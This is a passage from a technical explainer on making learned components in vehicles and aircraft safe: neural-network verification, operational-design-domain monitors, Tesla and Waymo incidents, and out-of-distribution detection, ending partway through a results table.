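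### Proofs for every input in a region

Where a network has only a few numerical inputs, engineers can do much better than sampling. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) gives the usual form of the problem:

for every x, if P(x) then Q(f(x)),

where P is a condition on the inputs and Q a condition on the network's outputs. This is Hoare's precondition again, so a proof covers every input that satisfies P, tested or not.

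The best-known early results are in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which studied 45 small networks built for a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks were meant to replace a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each takes five numbers: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the two aircraft's speeds. It scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right.

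Each network has 300 internal units that output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of earlier values. If we know which units are on (z above zero) and which are off, the network reduces to linear equations, and a standard method can check whether any input in the region breaks the rule. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, far too many to try. Reluplex works out the range of values each unit can take, which shows that many units are always on or always off in the region. It tries both options for a unit only when necessary. Katz and colleagues often found that trying both options for about 10 per cent of the units settled all the others.

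They proved, for example, that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in specified situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. They also found an input for which one network contradicted the table it was meant to replace. One proof took 50 hours, and some other attempts ran out of time. Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even with no failures, that many independent tests would show only that the failure rate is below about 2 in a million, whereas a proof rules out failures of the stated kind.

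Verification has since become much faster. In the 2026 competition, three programs settled all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks within the limit of 116 seconds per question, proving 139 properties and refuting 47. For networks like these, the fourth premise holds for any property that someone can state and prove.

People still have to choose which properties to prove. Katz and colleagues did not prove that following the networks' advice prevents collisions, which also depends on how the aircraft move. The verification programs can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one incorrect or unsupported answer from 8 of the 13 programs, including one from the winner. The second-place program, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, had no such errors. Many programs also analyse the network as if it used exact real numbers, but it runs on rounded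 ones, so an answer very close to a limit can differ between the analysis and the running network. In the long term, the organisers aim to require proofs that another program can check.

### Why images are harder to specify

Programs can now prove some properties of large networks. In 2026, the winning program proved all 18 properties set for VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Each property concerned small changes to some or all of the pixels in one photograph.

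Other image networks remain hard to verify, even when engineers train them to make proofs easier. One such network classified 84 per cent of tiny test photographs correctly, but the winning program could prove for only 66 per cent of the photographs that the answer was correct and would stay correct if each pixel value changed by up to 2 on the 255-point scale. A similar network, trained for changes of up to 8, classified 57 per cent correctly, and the program could prove the answers for 35 per cent against changes of that size.

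The larger problem is that these small changes do not correspond to operating conditions. Limiting the change in each pixel value to 2 allows faint speckle patterns that no camera would produce, but excludes an image of the same cyclist half a metre further left, because moving the cyclist changes many pixels by far more than 2.

One set of problems in the competition started from a physical condition, the movement of an indoor robot's camera. The winner proved 93 of 100 properties, but the movements were tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or a turn of 0.00025° either way. The revised landing cone allows 48° of yaw. Covering that range in 0.0005° steps would take 96,000 proofs for one aircraft position, one runway and one kind of light.

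A proof about the shuttle's domain would need a precondition such as "every image the camera could take of a cyclist in rain below 2.5 mm an hour", and nobody knows how to write that in terms of pixels. According to *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026), few studies verify networks directly on camera images, which lack the structure of inputs such as position and velocity.

A promising way around this is to put a model of the camera in front of the network. Another set of problems in the competition concerned a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. Researchers had trained a second network to generate those images from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that represent all other variation in the scene. The combined network has only these four inputs, and several programs settled all 60 properties in question, proving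 59 and refuting one.

In the earlier notation x = h(c, u), the generator replaces h, and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 replace everything in u, such as tyre marks, shadows and parked aircraft. The proofs hold for every image the generator can produce. If it can't produce images of a freshly resurfaced taxiway, the proofs don't cover one, and engineers still face the earlier question of whether they have translated the operating conditions into the right set of images.

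## Checking the limits in operation with explicit rules

The fifth premise is that the system detects when it is leaving its domain, early enough to respond safely. A runtime monitor does this by checking conditions, inputs or outputs during operation, and it can reject a result or start a fallback. Dario and colleagues sort monitors by what they examine. ODD monitors check the operating conditions, out-of-distribution monitors compare each input with the training data, and a third group looks for unusual behaviour in the model's internal states or outputs. ODD monitors are the simplest, because checking many conditions takes only a clock, a thermometer or a satellite receiver, plus a few lines of ordinary code.

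### A rule for the town shuttle

Seven of the nine statements in the shuttle's ODD translate directly into a rule. If r is rainfall in mm/h, T is air temperature in °C and v is speed in km/h, the shuttle may drive only while

(inside the town loop) and (at least 1 h after sunrise) and (at least 1 h before sunset) and (no snow) and (r < 2.5) and (T ≥ 3) and (T ≤ 35) and (v ≤ 40) and (r = 0 or v ≤ 25).

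The rule contains ten true-or-false conditions, which have 1,024 combinations, but modified condition/decision coverage can require as few as 11 tests. Boundary tests add values such as 2.4 and 2.5 mm/h. Engineers can also read the rule to see what it does.

The first condition is a geofence, which developers store as a polygon on a map marking the edge of the permitted area. To test a position, the software draws a straight line outwards from it and counts how many times the line crosses the edge. An odd number means the position is inside.

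Regulators already use limits of this kind. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires manufacturers seeking a permit for public use to identify the ODD and describe commonly occurring restricted conditions. The DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* lists WeRide as limited to San Jose and Santa Clara, in daytime, at up to 50 mph. Zoox may drive at up to 40 mph in Foster City and 45 mph in San Francisco. A computer can check all of these limits using a map, a clock and a speedometer. Both entries also mention "light rain", which a computer can check only after someone defines it numerically.

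An aircraft can check the landing cone in the same way, by comparing its position and attitude with six ranges. Torens, Durak and colleagues discuss turning a domain description into a monitor for aircraft in a 2024 conference paper, *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-Based Aviation Systems*, which Christensen and colleagues cite.

### Measurements, independence and margins

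The shuttle's rule leaves out two statements, one that excludes road works and one that lists the permitted road users. No ordinary sensor measures either condition. To check them, the shuttle would have to recognise traffic cones or a horse in a camera image, which is the learned component's task.

If the same network drives the shuttle and reports road works, one mistake can make it fail at both tasks. Suppose the network misses 1 closure in 100, and a separate detector also misses 1 in 100. If their misses are independent, they will both miss the same closure about once in 10,000 closures. If the same glare or unusual cones cause both to fail, they could both miss as many as 1 in 100. The town's list of planned road works would be a much more independent source, although it won't include emergency repairs, such as those to a burst water main.

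Software can partly check the camera by calculating the average brightness of an image's pixels and the standard deviation of their brightness, which is a measure of contrast. A rule might reject any image with an average below 40 or above 215 on the 255-point scale, or with a standard deviation below 15 (these limits are invented). It would catch a covered lens, a badly wrong exposure and thick fog without relying on the network's output.

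Mist and a dirty lens both lower contrast, which made contrast a poor way to describe permitted weather. This ambiguity matters less for a monitor, because the network receives a poor image in either case. But checking brightness and contrast reveals little about what is in the picture. Images of the van with a life-size cyclist on its doors and of a freshly resurfaced runway have normal values for both.

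Every measurement has an error, so the rule also needs a margin. Suppose the aircraft's navigation system is accurate to within 5 metres on either side. To be sure the aircraft is inside the 2024 landing cone, the monitor has to narrow the cone by 5 metres on each side, or 10 metres in total. At 3 nautical miles the cone is about 780 metres wide, so this hardly matters. At the near end it is 21 metres wide, so the margin removes almost half of it, and the monitor will reject many approaches that were inside the cone.

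If rain measurements fluctuate around 2.5 mm/h, a single threshold at that value would make the shuttle stop and start repeatedly. Engineers usually use two thresholds to prevent this. The shuttle might stop at 2.5 mm/h and set off again only after the measurements have stayed below 2 mm/h for ten minutes.

### Whether the warning comes early enough

A correct alarm can still come too late. Let W be the warning time, from the first measurable sign of trouble to the moment when the learned component is no longer reliable. Let D be the delay before the monitor reacts, and F the time that the fallback takes. The monitor works only if

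W > D + F.

Suppose the shuttle's ODD also requires visibility of at least 100 metres. On a misty morning, visibility falls by 10 metres a minute. The sensor averages its readings over one minute, and the shuttle needs two minutes to reach a lay-by, so D + F is three minutes. Visibility falls by 30 metres in that time, so an alarm set a little above 130 metres is early enough.

The monitor that handled the mist is useless if the shuttle drives into a fog bank where visibility falls from 300 to 100 metres over 20 metres of road. At 40 km/h the shuttle covers that distance in 1.8 seconds, long before the sensor has finished averaging. To give three minutes' warning at this rate, the alarm threshold would have to be about 20 kilometres, and the shuttle would hardly ever run. Even if the alarm were instant, braking hard at 3 m/s² would take 21 metres, so the shuttle would stop just past the point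 where visibility reaches the limit.

Warning time depends on the kind of limit. The route planner has the edge of a geofence before the trip starts, so it can avoid any route that crosses it. Weather forecasts may give hours of warning but are less precise. If workers closed a street ten minutes ago, the shuttle may get no warning until it is close enough to recognise the cones.

### Fallbacks, and when stopping is dangerous

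The obvious fallback for a slow shuttle is to pull over, but an aircraft on approach has to abandon the landing and climb away, guided by instruments or a pilot that do not depend on the runway camera. This takes time and fuel, and the aircraft still has to land somewhere.

On a motorway, stopping may be more dangerous than carrying on. A driver who approaches a stationary car at 65 mph, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 130 metres to stop. If a bend hides the car until it is 100 metres away, the driver hits it. The automated vehicle therefore has to keep driving until it reaches a safer place, and it may need the component that the monitor has just flagged as unreliable. Developers can reduce this problem with a simpler system that only has to hold the lane and slow down, but that system needs its own domain and evidence.

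A person can be the fallback too, as at Level 3, which adds the person's reaction time to F.

### Driver assistance outside its intended roads

In 2016 a Tesla Model S hit a lorry in Florida, killing the car's driver. The car was using Autopilot, a Level 2 feature that kept it in its lane and controlled its speed. According to Consumer Reports, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes, and the driver's hands had been on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigated the crash, made the ODDs of Level 2 systems one of the safety issues in its inquiry. It put part of the blame on Tesla's failure to limit where Autopilot would work, for example to roads like Interstate highways.

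The failure here happened outside the conditions the engineers had designed the system for, and nothing in the car enforced that limit. A limit on road type is about as easy to enforce as any limit can be, because a road's type seldom changes and a map can record it. The car can look up the type long before it reaches the road, without using a learned component.

The board called on manufacturers to build in safeguards that restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. According to NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, the board also called on federal agencies to verify that manufacturers had done so, but it cannot enforce its recommendations. IndustryWeek's *US Officials Slam Tesla Over Inaction on Safety Upgrades* reports that five other carmakers replied with the steps they were taking, and only Tesla gave no official response.

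*US report urges better safeguards for automated cars following Tesla crash investigation*, from the European Transport Safety Council, describes changes Tesla made to Autopilot. Tesla shortened the wait before the car warned a driver whose hands were off the wheel, and added a "preferred road" constraint to the timing of these alerts. The timing therefore apparently depended on the road, which is a much weaker limit than preventing Autopilot from running on unsuitable roads.

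After investigating another crash, in Mountain View, California, the board made a more pointed recommendation to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. It asked the agency to evaluate whether the ability to use Autopilot outside its intended ODD poses an unreasonable safety risk (quoted in NHTSA, 2020). In NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021), the board still asked for better oversight of systems that may operate outside their domains. By then, four years after the first recommendations, the main obstacle was getting anyone to require the rule.

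### Waymo and the flooded road

Waymo runs driverless taxis in American cities, so it can't rely on a driver to monitor the limits of its operational design domain. For California, Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) includes freeways and all other road types, all speed limits, all hours, and "all rain, fog, and other conditions". It excludes driverless operation only when there is widespread snow or ice on the road. It doesn't list floods or road works, so a reader would naturally assume that the domain includes both.

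The statement also describes narrower "operating parameters", which Waymo may change for some or all of its vehicles according to the time of day, the weather or road features. If a vehicle encounters conditions outside its current parameters, it should be able to reach a minimal risk condition.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo reports in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA, that the car detected the water as potentially impassable, slowed down and drove on. The error was in how the car responded to the detection, so an additional flood detector would have added no new information.

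The filing doesn't give the location, and the California statement doesn't apply in other states. But the failure most likely happened on a road and in weather that the domain allowed. On the same day, Waymo changed its "approved scope of operation" to exclude additional conditions with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads, which would have been unnecessary if the scope had already excluded them.

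The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA describes the interim remedy as tighter weather constraints and updated maps, with a final remedy still under development at the time. One advantage of the restriction is that the company can check for flood risk in advance, whereas a car detects a flooded road only at the last moment. The cars no longer have to respond correctly to a flood if they avoid the places and times where floods are likely. But they will also miss many trips on roads that turn out to be dry.

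### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Road closures were harder to handle. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into planned road works. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where crews were working. Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the road works, or both. The company restricted freeway driving after each group of events and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June.

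The July version of Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the remedy. New software recognised road works better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car if it might already be in them. Waymo also improved its procedures for identifying planned works in advance, and made more remote assistance available to cars that still drove into a closure. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

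*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites new recall documents that list eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. Waymo had counted thirteen incidents in the spring. The new software didn't solve the problem, and we can't tell whether it helped without knowing how many closures the cars met in each period.

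On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from every freeway in the state. Besides the closures, it cited a car that appeared to attempt to bypass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then suspended freeway trips elsewhere too. It had offered them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

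The closures are less clear-cut than the flood, because a closed lane is a piece of road whose status has changed. The freeway was inside the declared domain in California. The statement covers road types and areas "accessible" for ride-hailing, so Waymo could argue that a lane behind a row of cones is outside. But the car is still inside its domain as it approaches the cones, and driving there includes recognising that it must not pass them. The DMV evidently agrees. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), Waymo must show that its cars recognise road works and emergency vehicles and handle them safely before the DMV will lift the ban, and the terms describe both as situations "within their operational design domain".

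A rule like the shuttle's would have caught none of this without data on the closures. The cars were on mapped roads of a permitted type, and the declared limits on weather, speed and time did not exclude them. The Phoenix works were planned in advance, so an up-to-date list of closures could have kept the cars away. No list could include the traffic break, because the police create it on the spot and it moves along the road. The car has to recognise within seconds what the patrol cars are doing, so the check again depends on learned components.

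### Narrowing the domain as a remedy

In both cases Waymo first narrowed the conditions in which its cars drive, which was fast. All the affected cars had the flood restriction on the day of the incident, whereas the first software remedy for road works reached the whole fleet about six weeks after the events of 18 May. But changing the software is not always slower. Rivers notes that on the same day as the November recall, Waymo filed another over cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled, and had fixed that fault before filing.

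Narrowing the domain also makes a safety claim easier to support. Testing each of the shuttle's 1,024 combinations of conditions separately took about 30.7 million tests. If the operator excludes both the heaviest band of rain and low sun ahead, 576 combinations remain and the number of tests falls to about 17.3 million. Waymo's driverless cars currently don't drive on freeways, so the company no longer has to show that they recognise closed freeway lanes.

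An assessor has to know which ODD is in force. Waymo's declared ODD for California, as the DMV approved it in November 2025, includes freeways, but its cars no longer use them. The flood restriction likewise changed the "approved scope of operation", a phrase that doesn't appear in the declared ODD. If a safety argument uses the ODD as a precondition, its evidence has to refer to the current restrictions and include a record of when they changed.

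Excluding freeways makes the service less useful, and passengers whose route would normally use one may have longer trips. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) reported fewer injury crashes than human benchmarks, but those benchmarks were for surface streets, so the comparison doesn't show whether excluding freeways makes passengers safer. Passengers who now drive themselves on the freeway may face either more risk than before or less. Those who stay with Waymo will spend more time on streets with pedestrians and cyclists.

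Limits can also slow development, as Consumer Reports said of the NTSB's proposals, because a system that never operates in a condition produces no evidence about it. Waymo can still gather evidence about freeways because, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, it is still testing on them with trained specialists at the wheel.

The DMV may need many such tests. It has published no target failure rate, but suppose it wanted 95 per cent confidence that a car enters fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the closures it meets. By the 3/n rule, that takes about 3,000 independent encounters without a failure. Ten cars passing the same cones on the same night count as little more than one encounter, so a few months of driving without a failure after a software update could easily provide too few.

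Frequent exits from the domain also carry risks. If a fleet makes half a million trips a week, 1 trip in 100 ends with an emergency stop at the edge of the domain, and 1 such stop in 100,000 injures somebody, there are 5,000 stops a week and an injury about every 20 weeks. If a tighter limit on rain raises the share of interrupted trips to 1 in 20, there is an injury about every four weeks. The tighter limit is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than the extra stops cause.

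This objection applies mainly to conditions that change during a trip. Removing freeways from the map causes hardly any exits from the operating domain, because the planner never sends a car there. Suspending freeway trips was the right decision after a second run of incidents followed a supposed fix. A limit on rain is harder to set well, since the car can start a trip in dry weather and be on a fast road when the rain begins. Operators can avoid some mid-trip stops by refusing trips when the forecast is poor, as Waymo in effect did with floods, but they will then turn away passengers on days when the rain never comes.

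## How out-of-distribution detection works

A rule like the shuttle's checks the conditions around a vehicle, but an image can be bad even when those conditions are fine. When Dario and colleagues added heavy digital noise to 2,212 test images of runways, their network's error rate rose from 20 to 82 per cent. The noise did not change the aircraft's recorded position and attitude, so a rule that checks the landing cone would give the same result for the noisy images as for the clean ones.

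Simple statistics such as brightness and the number of edges were enough to detect this noise, but they would miss the van with a life-size cyclist on its doors. Engineers therefore use out-of-distribution detectors, which score each input by how closely it resembles the training data. The system rejects inputs with low scores.

### The domain, the training data and the model

The model scope is the set of inputs that a particular trained model handles correctly. People often confuse it with the ODD and the training distribution, and those two with each other. Retraining a network changes its scope, but the ODD changes only when somebody decides to change it.

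Take the European traffic-sign detector that Hodge and colleagues use as an example, and suppose its ODD also requires daylight.

| Input | In the ODD? | In the training distribution? | In the model scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clean stop sign in sunshine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A common speed-limit sign that the network misreads | Yes | Yes | No |
| A rare European sign, missing from the training images, that the network misreads | Yes | No | No |
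| A stop sign covered in stickers, unlike any in the training images, that the network reads correctly | Yes | No | Yes |
| A stop sign at night, when night photographs got into the training set by mistake | No | Yes | Yes |
| A Chinese sign with no European counterpart | No | No | No |

Safety depends most directly on whether an input is within the model scope, which is the set of inputs that the network gets right. Calculating that scope would require the correct answer for every input, and anyone who had those answers would not need the network. Out-of-distribution detectors instead check whether an input resembles the training data. Even a detector that judged resemblance perfectly would reject an unusual input that the network reads correctly, such as a stop sign with stickers, and accept a typical-looking speed-limit sign that the network misreads.

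The training distribution has no sharp boundary. Engineers have examples drawn from it but no formula for it, and it may give even a very odd image some small probability. In practice, a detector labels an input "out of distribution" when the input's score falls below a threshold that somebody chose.

### Changes in appearance and changes in content

A stop sign looks different in fog than in sunshine but means the same thing. This is a covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes but the probability of each answer for a given input, p(y | x), stays the same. A semantic shift is a change in content, such as the appearance of a type of sign that the training data did not include.

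When fog obscures a sign of a known type, the correct answer is still among the network's possible outputs, and the network may well choose it. If the sign's type is not among those outputs, every answer the network can give is wrong.

Hodge and colleagues also count "concept shift", in which p(x) stays the same but p(y | x) changes, as semantic. If a government changed what an existing sign requires of drivers, the camera's images would stay the same. No detector that examines images could flag the change, so someone would have to update the software to reflect the new law.

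Most research on detectors concerns new content. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark, compares nearly 40 methods on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. The standard task is to pick out images that belong to none of those categories. The benchmark also has a "full-spectrum" setting, in which the system should still accept known objects whose appearance has changed. A safety engineer may want the opposite, such as rejecting foggy images until somebody has shown that the network can handle fog. Before relying on a benchmark score, the engineer has to check which images the detector was supposed to reject.

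### Scores from the network's answers

The simplest score is the network's confidence in its own answer. For each of K possible signs, the network calculates a raw score z, and a function called softmax turns these into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)).

The detector takes the highest probability the network gives to any known sign and rejects the image if that probability is too low. This works when the highest probability is lower for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. But the probabilities of the known signs always add up to 100 per cent, so the network cannot assign any probability to the image showing something else.

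The energy score uses the same raw scores without forcing them to add up to a fixed total:

s(x) = log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)).

Suppose a network knows three signs and gives a clear stop sign raw scores of 12, 7 and 5. It gives a red advertisement 5, 0 and −2. The highest softmax probability is 99.2 per cent for both, because softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores. The energy score (the negative of the energy) is about 12 for the stop sign and 5 for the advertisement, so a threshold of 8 would separate them. This helps only if unfamiliar images produce lower raw scores.

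### Distances in feature space

A network converts an image x into a long list of numbers called features, written φ(x), before it gives an answer. Images that the network treats as similar have similar features, so a detector can measure how far a new image's features are from those of the training images.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, describe the usual form of the Mahalanobis distance. Engineers calculate the average features μ_c of the training images in each class c, and a matrix Σ that describes how features vary within classes. The distance from an image to a class is

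d(x, c) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c),

and the score is minus the distance to the nearest class. The matrix makes a deviation count for more in directions where training images vary little. If the features of stop signs typically vary by 1 unit in one direction and by 10 in another, an image 5 units from the average has a distance of 25 in the first direction but only 0.25 in the second.

Measuring distance to a class average assumes that each class forms a single cluster around that average. If stop signs form two clusters, one for new signs and one for faded signs, the class average lies in the gap between the clusters. The method then treats an image near that average as familiar even though no training image is close to it. Nearest-neighbour methods avoid this by measuring the distance from φ(x) to the features of its k-th closest training image, but they have to store and search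 the training features.

### Likelihood and reconstruction error

Other detectors learn what the training images look like without using the classifier. A generative model trained on those images can estimate the likelihood p(x) of a new one, and the detector rejects images for which log p(x) is low. This seems the most direct way to detect a departure from the training distribution, but it is difficult to estimate a probability accurately over hundreds of thousands of pixel values.

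An autoencoder avoids estimating a probability. This is a network that compresses an image into far fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild it. Since it has practised only on training images, it should rebuild similar images well and others badly. The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the n values of the image and those of the rebuilt version x′:

e(x) = (1/n) · [(x₁ − x′₁)² + (x₂ − x′₂)² + … + (x_n − x′_n)²].

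An image with a high error counts as out of distribution.

### Comparing images with words

A vision-language model is trained on pictures and their captions, so it can measure how well a picture matches a phrase. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tested detectors that compare each image with two lists of names, one for the permitted categories and one for other things. If h(x) represents the image and t a name, the score is

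s(x) = A / (A + B),

where A is the sum of exp(h(x)·t / 0.01) over the permitted names and B is the same sum over the other names. Dividing by 0.01 makes small differences matter. An image with a similarity of 0.27 to "stop sign" and 0.30 to "red advertisement" has a score of only about 5 per cent if those are the only two names.

### Detectors that depend on the monitored network

Softmax and energy scores use the monitored network's outputs, and distance methods normally use its features. If that network gives a Chinese sign nearly the same features as a European one, no score calculated from those features will separate the two. Generative models and separate autoencoders use only the input, so they avoid this weakness but have others. A vision-language model also doesn't depend on the monitored network's features, unless it is the model being monitored.

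Hodge and colleagues call a detector a filter if it is built into the monitored model and a wrapper if it is added around the model. A filter is efficient because it needs only one algorithm, but its performance depends on the model's. Dario and colleagues would not use the term "out-of-distribution detection" for methods that use the model's features or answers. An alarm from such a method may mean that the input is strange, or that the model has misread an ordinary one. They judge these methods by whether the alarms catch the model's errors.

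Evidence that a detector recognises unfamiliar images is different from evidence that it catches mistakes, and a safety argument benefits from keeping the two separate. Most published benchmarks measure only whether a detector recognises unfamiliar images, whichever kind of detector they test.

### Setting the threshold and measuring the result

To set a threshold, engineers typically take familiar images that they did not use for training and choose what share of them the detector should accept, often 95 per cent. With 2,000 such images, they put the threshold just above the 100th lowest score. They need no unfamiliar images for this, which helps because they can't know which ones the system will meet. But the method fixes only the false-alarm rate, at 5 per cent. The share of unfamiliar images that the detector catches depends on what those images are.

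One of the two figures researchers usually report is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50 per cent and perfect separation gives 100. Because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, it doesn't show how the detector performs at the threshold a system uses.

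Researchers use the name "false positive rate at 95 per cent", or FPR95, for two different measures. If "positive" means unfamiliar, FPR95 is the share of familiar images that cause false alarms when the detector catches 95 per cent of unfamiliar ones. Rozumnyi and colleagues use "positive" to mean familiar, so their FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95 per cent of familiar ones. A lower figure means fewer needless interruptions under the first definition and fewer missed dangers under the second.

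### Why most alarms are false

Consider a detector that catches 95 per cent of unfamiliar frames and raises false alarms on 5 per cent of familiar ones. Its FPR95 is 5 per cent by either definition, which would be an excellent result on most benchmarks. Suppose 1 frame in 1,000 from the shuttle's camera is out of distribution. Then the share of alarms that are correct is

(0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.019,

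or about 2 per cent. In 100,000 frames, the detector correctly flags 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and wrongly flags 4,995 of the others. At ten frames a second, that is a false alarm every two seconds on average, and a shuttle that stopped for each one would hardly move.

For half of its alarms to be correct, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent while still catching 95 per cent of unfamiliar frames. Moving the threshold to reduce false alarms will also make the detector catch fewer unfamiliar frames.

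The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common unfamiliar frames are. On a foggy morning when they make up 1 frame in 10, 68 per cent of the same detector's alarms are correct. AUROC and FPR95 are the same on both days because neither depends on how often unfamiliar frames occur.

Combining several frames can reduce false alarms. Sämann and Gross (2023), in *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving*, added a second output to a road-scene network so that it also rebuilt its input image. They trained it on 2,392 simulated images of driving at dawn, then tested it on other dawn images and on scenes with night, fog, rain and other conditions. They measured the quality of the rebuilt image in decibels:

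PSNR = 10 · log(1 / e(x)).

Dawn images mostly scored between 18 and 22, and the others between 13 and 20, so no threshold on a single frame's score could fully separate the two groups. Averaging the score over 50 frames separated them completely.

The simulator runs at five frames a second, so averaging over 50 frames takes ten seconds, during which the shuttle travels 111 metres at 40 km/h. That delay is acceptable for detecting nightfall but too long for an object that is in view for only three seconds. Averaging also does little to reduce false alarms with a lasting cause, such as an unusual but harmless building beside a bus stop.

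### The detector in the SMIRK safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned component of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. It is an early published example of a safety case that relies partly on an out-of-distribution detector.

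SMIRK's ODD is deliberately tiny. It covers single-lane rural roads with clear markings, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. SMIRK brakes only if the image passes this check and satisfies a few simple rules, such as that a pedestrian cannot be in midair.

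The autoencoder is meant to keep the car from braking for something that isn't a pedestrian. The team considered a driver unable to counteract sudden, needless braking, but a driver can still brake for a pedestrian that SMIRK misses. When the autoencoder rejects an image, it therefore leaves the decision to the driver. A driverless shuttle would need a different fallback because it would have no one to brake.

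The team first gave the autoencoder the whole image. This showed promise for detecting large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but an unfamiliar object on the road barely changed the reconstruction error because the background accounts for most of the pixels. They then gave it only the area around the detected object, which worked better for objects but left out the rest of the scene. A system that must detect both kinds of change may need two detectors.

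SMIRK rejects an object when the reconstruction error exceeds 0.004. At roughly this threshold, the number of rejected validation images matched the number of known outliers, which were simulated cylinders. For objects within 10 metres, the results were so unreliable that the team switched the detector off.

An independent group then tested SMIRK on figures and shapes that the developers had not used for training. One requirement allowed at most 0.1 false detections per 100 images within 80 metres. The pedestrian network alone produced 0.21 and failed. With the autoencoder, the rate fell to 0.015, and the system rejected every simulated cube and pyramid. The safety case therefore needs the autoencoder to meet this requirement.

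But the number of missed pedestrians within 80 metres rose from 210 to 2,972. Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 involved the only adult man in the test set, a construction worker. Road workers are within SMIRK's ODD, but the training images showed only a man in casual clothes, a man in a business suit and a woman in business casual. The detector worked as designed, since the worker was unlike the training data. SMIRK still met its requirements, because the miss rate within 50 metres was 3.2 per cent, below the limit of 7 per cent.

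Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence about objects other than pedestrians is limited, because in simulation these objects were always one of five geometric shapes. The tests show that the detector can tell a person from a simple shape such as a pyramid, which is much easier than telling a person from a statue.

### The best results in 2025 and 2026

In September 2026, Krumpl and colleagues compared 23 detectors on everyday photographs, medical images and industrial inspection images. Their own method, PRISM, joins features from several layers of the network and multiplies a Mahalanobis distance by a measure of how much of the image's features falls outside the main patterns in the training data. PRISM had the best mean AUROC, 93.9 per cent, and an improved Mahalanobis method came second with 89.1. Using the highest softmax probability gave 70.8, and using the energy score gave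 64.1.

Scores differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On images of wheat, the energy score had an AUROC of 26 per cent, so it usually rated unfamiliar images as more familiar than the wheat images. One detector that had been tuned with examples of unfamiliar images scored 98.4 per cent on the medical tasks but 54.4 per cent on ImageNet-1k, barely better than guessing. PRISM's main advantage is that it did fairly well on every task with the same settings and no such examples. It also added less than 1 per cent to the running time when the network processed at least 16 images at once.

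PRISM, the leading general-purpose method, had a mean FPR95 of about 24 per cent on the large-scale tasks. If 1 frame in 1,000 were unfamiliar, between 0.4 and 1.5 per cent of its alarms would be correct, depending on which definition of FPR95 applies. It would therefore still give far too many false alarms for a vehicle to stop at every alarm.

Results also depend on how closely the unfamiliar images resemble the known categories. A vision-language detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reached an AUROC of 96.7 per cent on textures, but 84.2 per cent on NINCO, a set of objects that look more like the known ones. Rozumnyi and colleagues found a wider range when they applied 21 detectors to one strong image classifier. This table gives the best result on six of their fifteen test sets, at a threshold that accepts 95 per cent of familiar images.

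| Test set | Unfamiliar images | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 10,000 | 1.2% |
| NINCO | 5,879 | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,802 | 18.8% |
| Textures | 5,640 | 21.2% |
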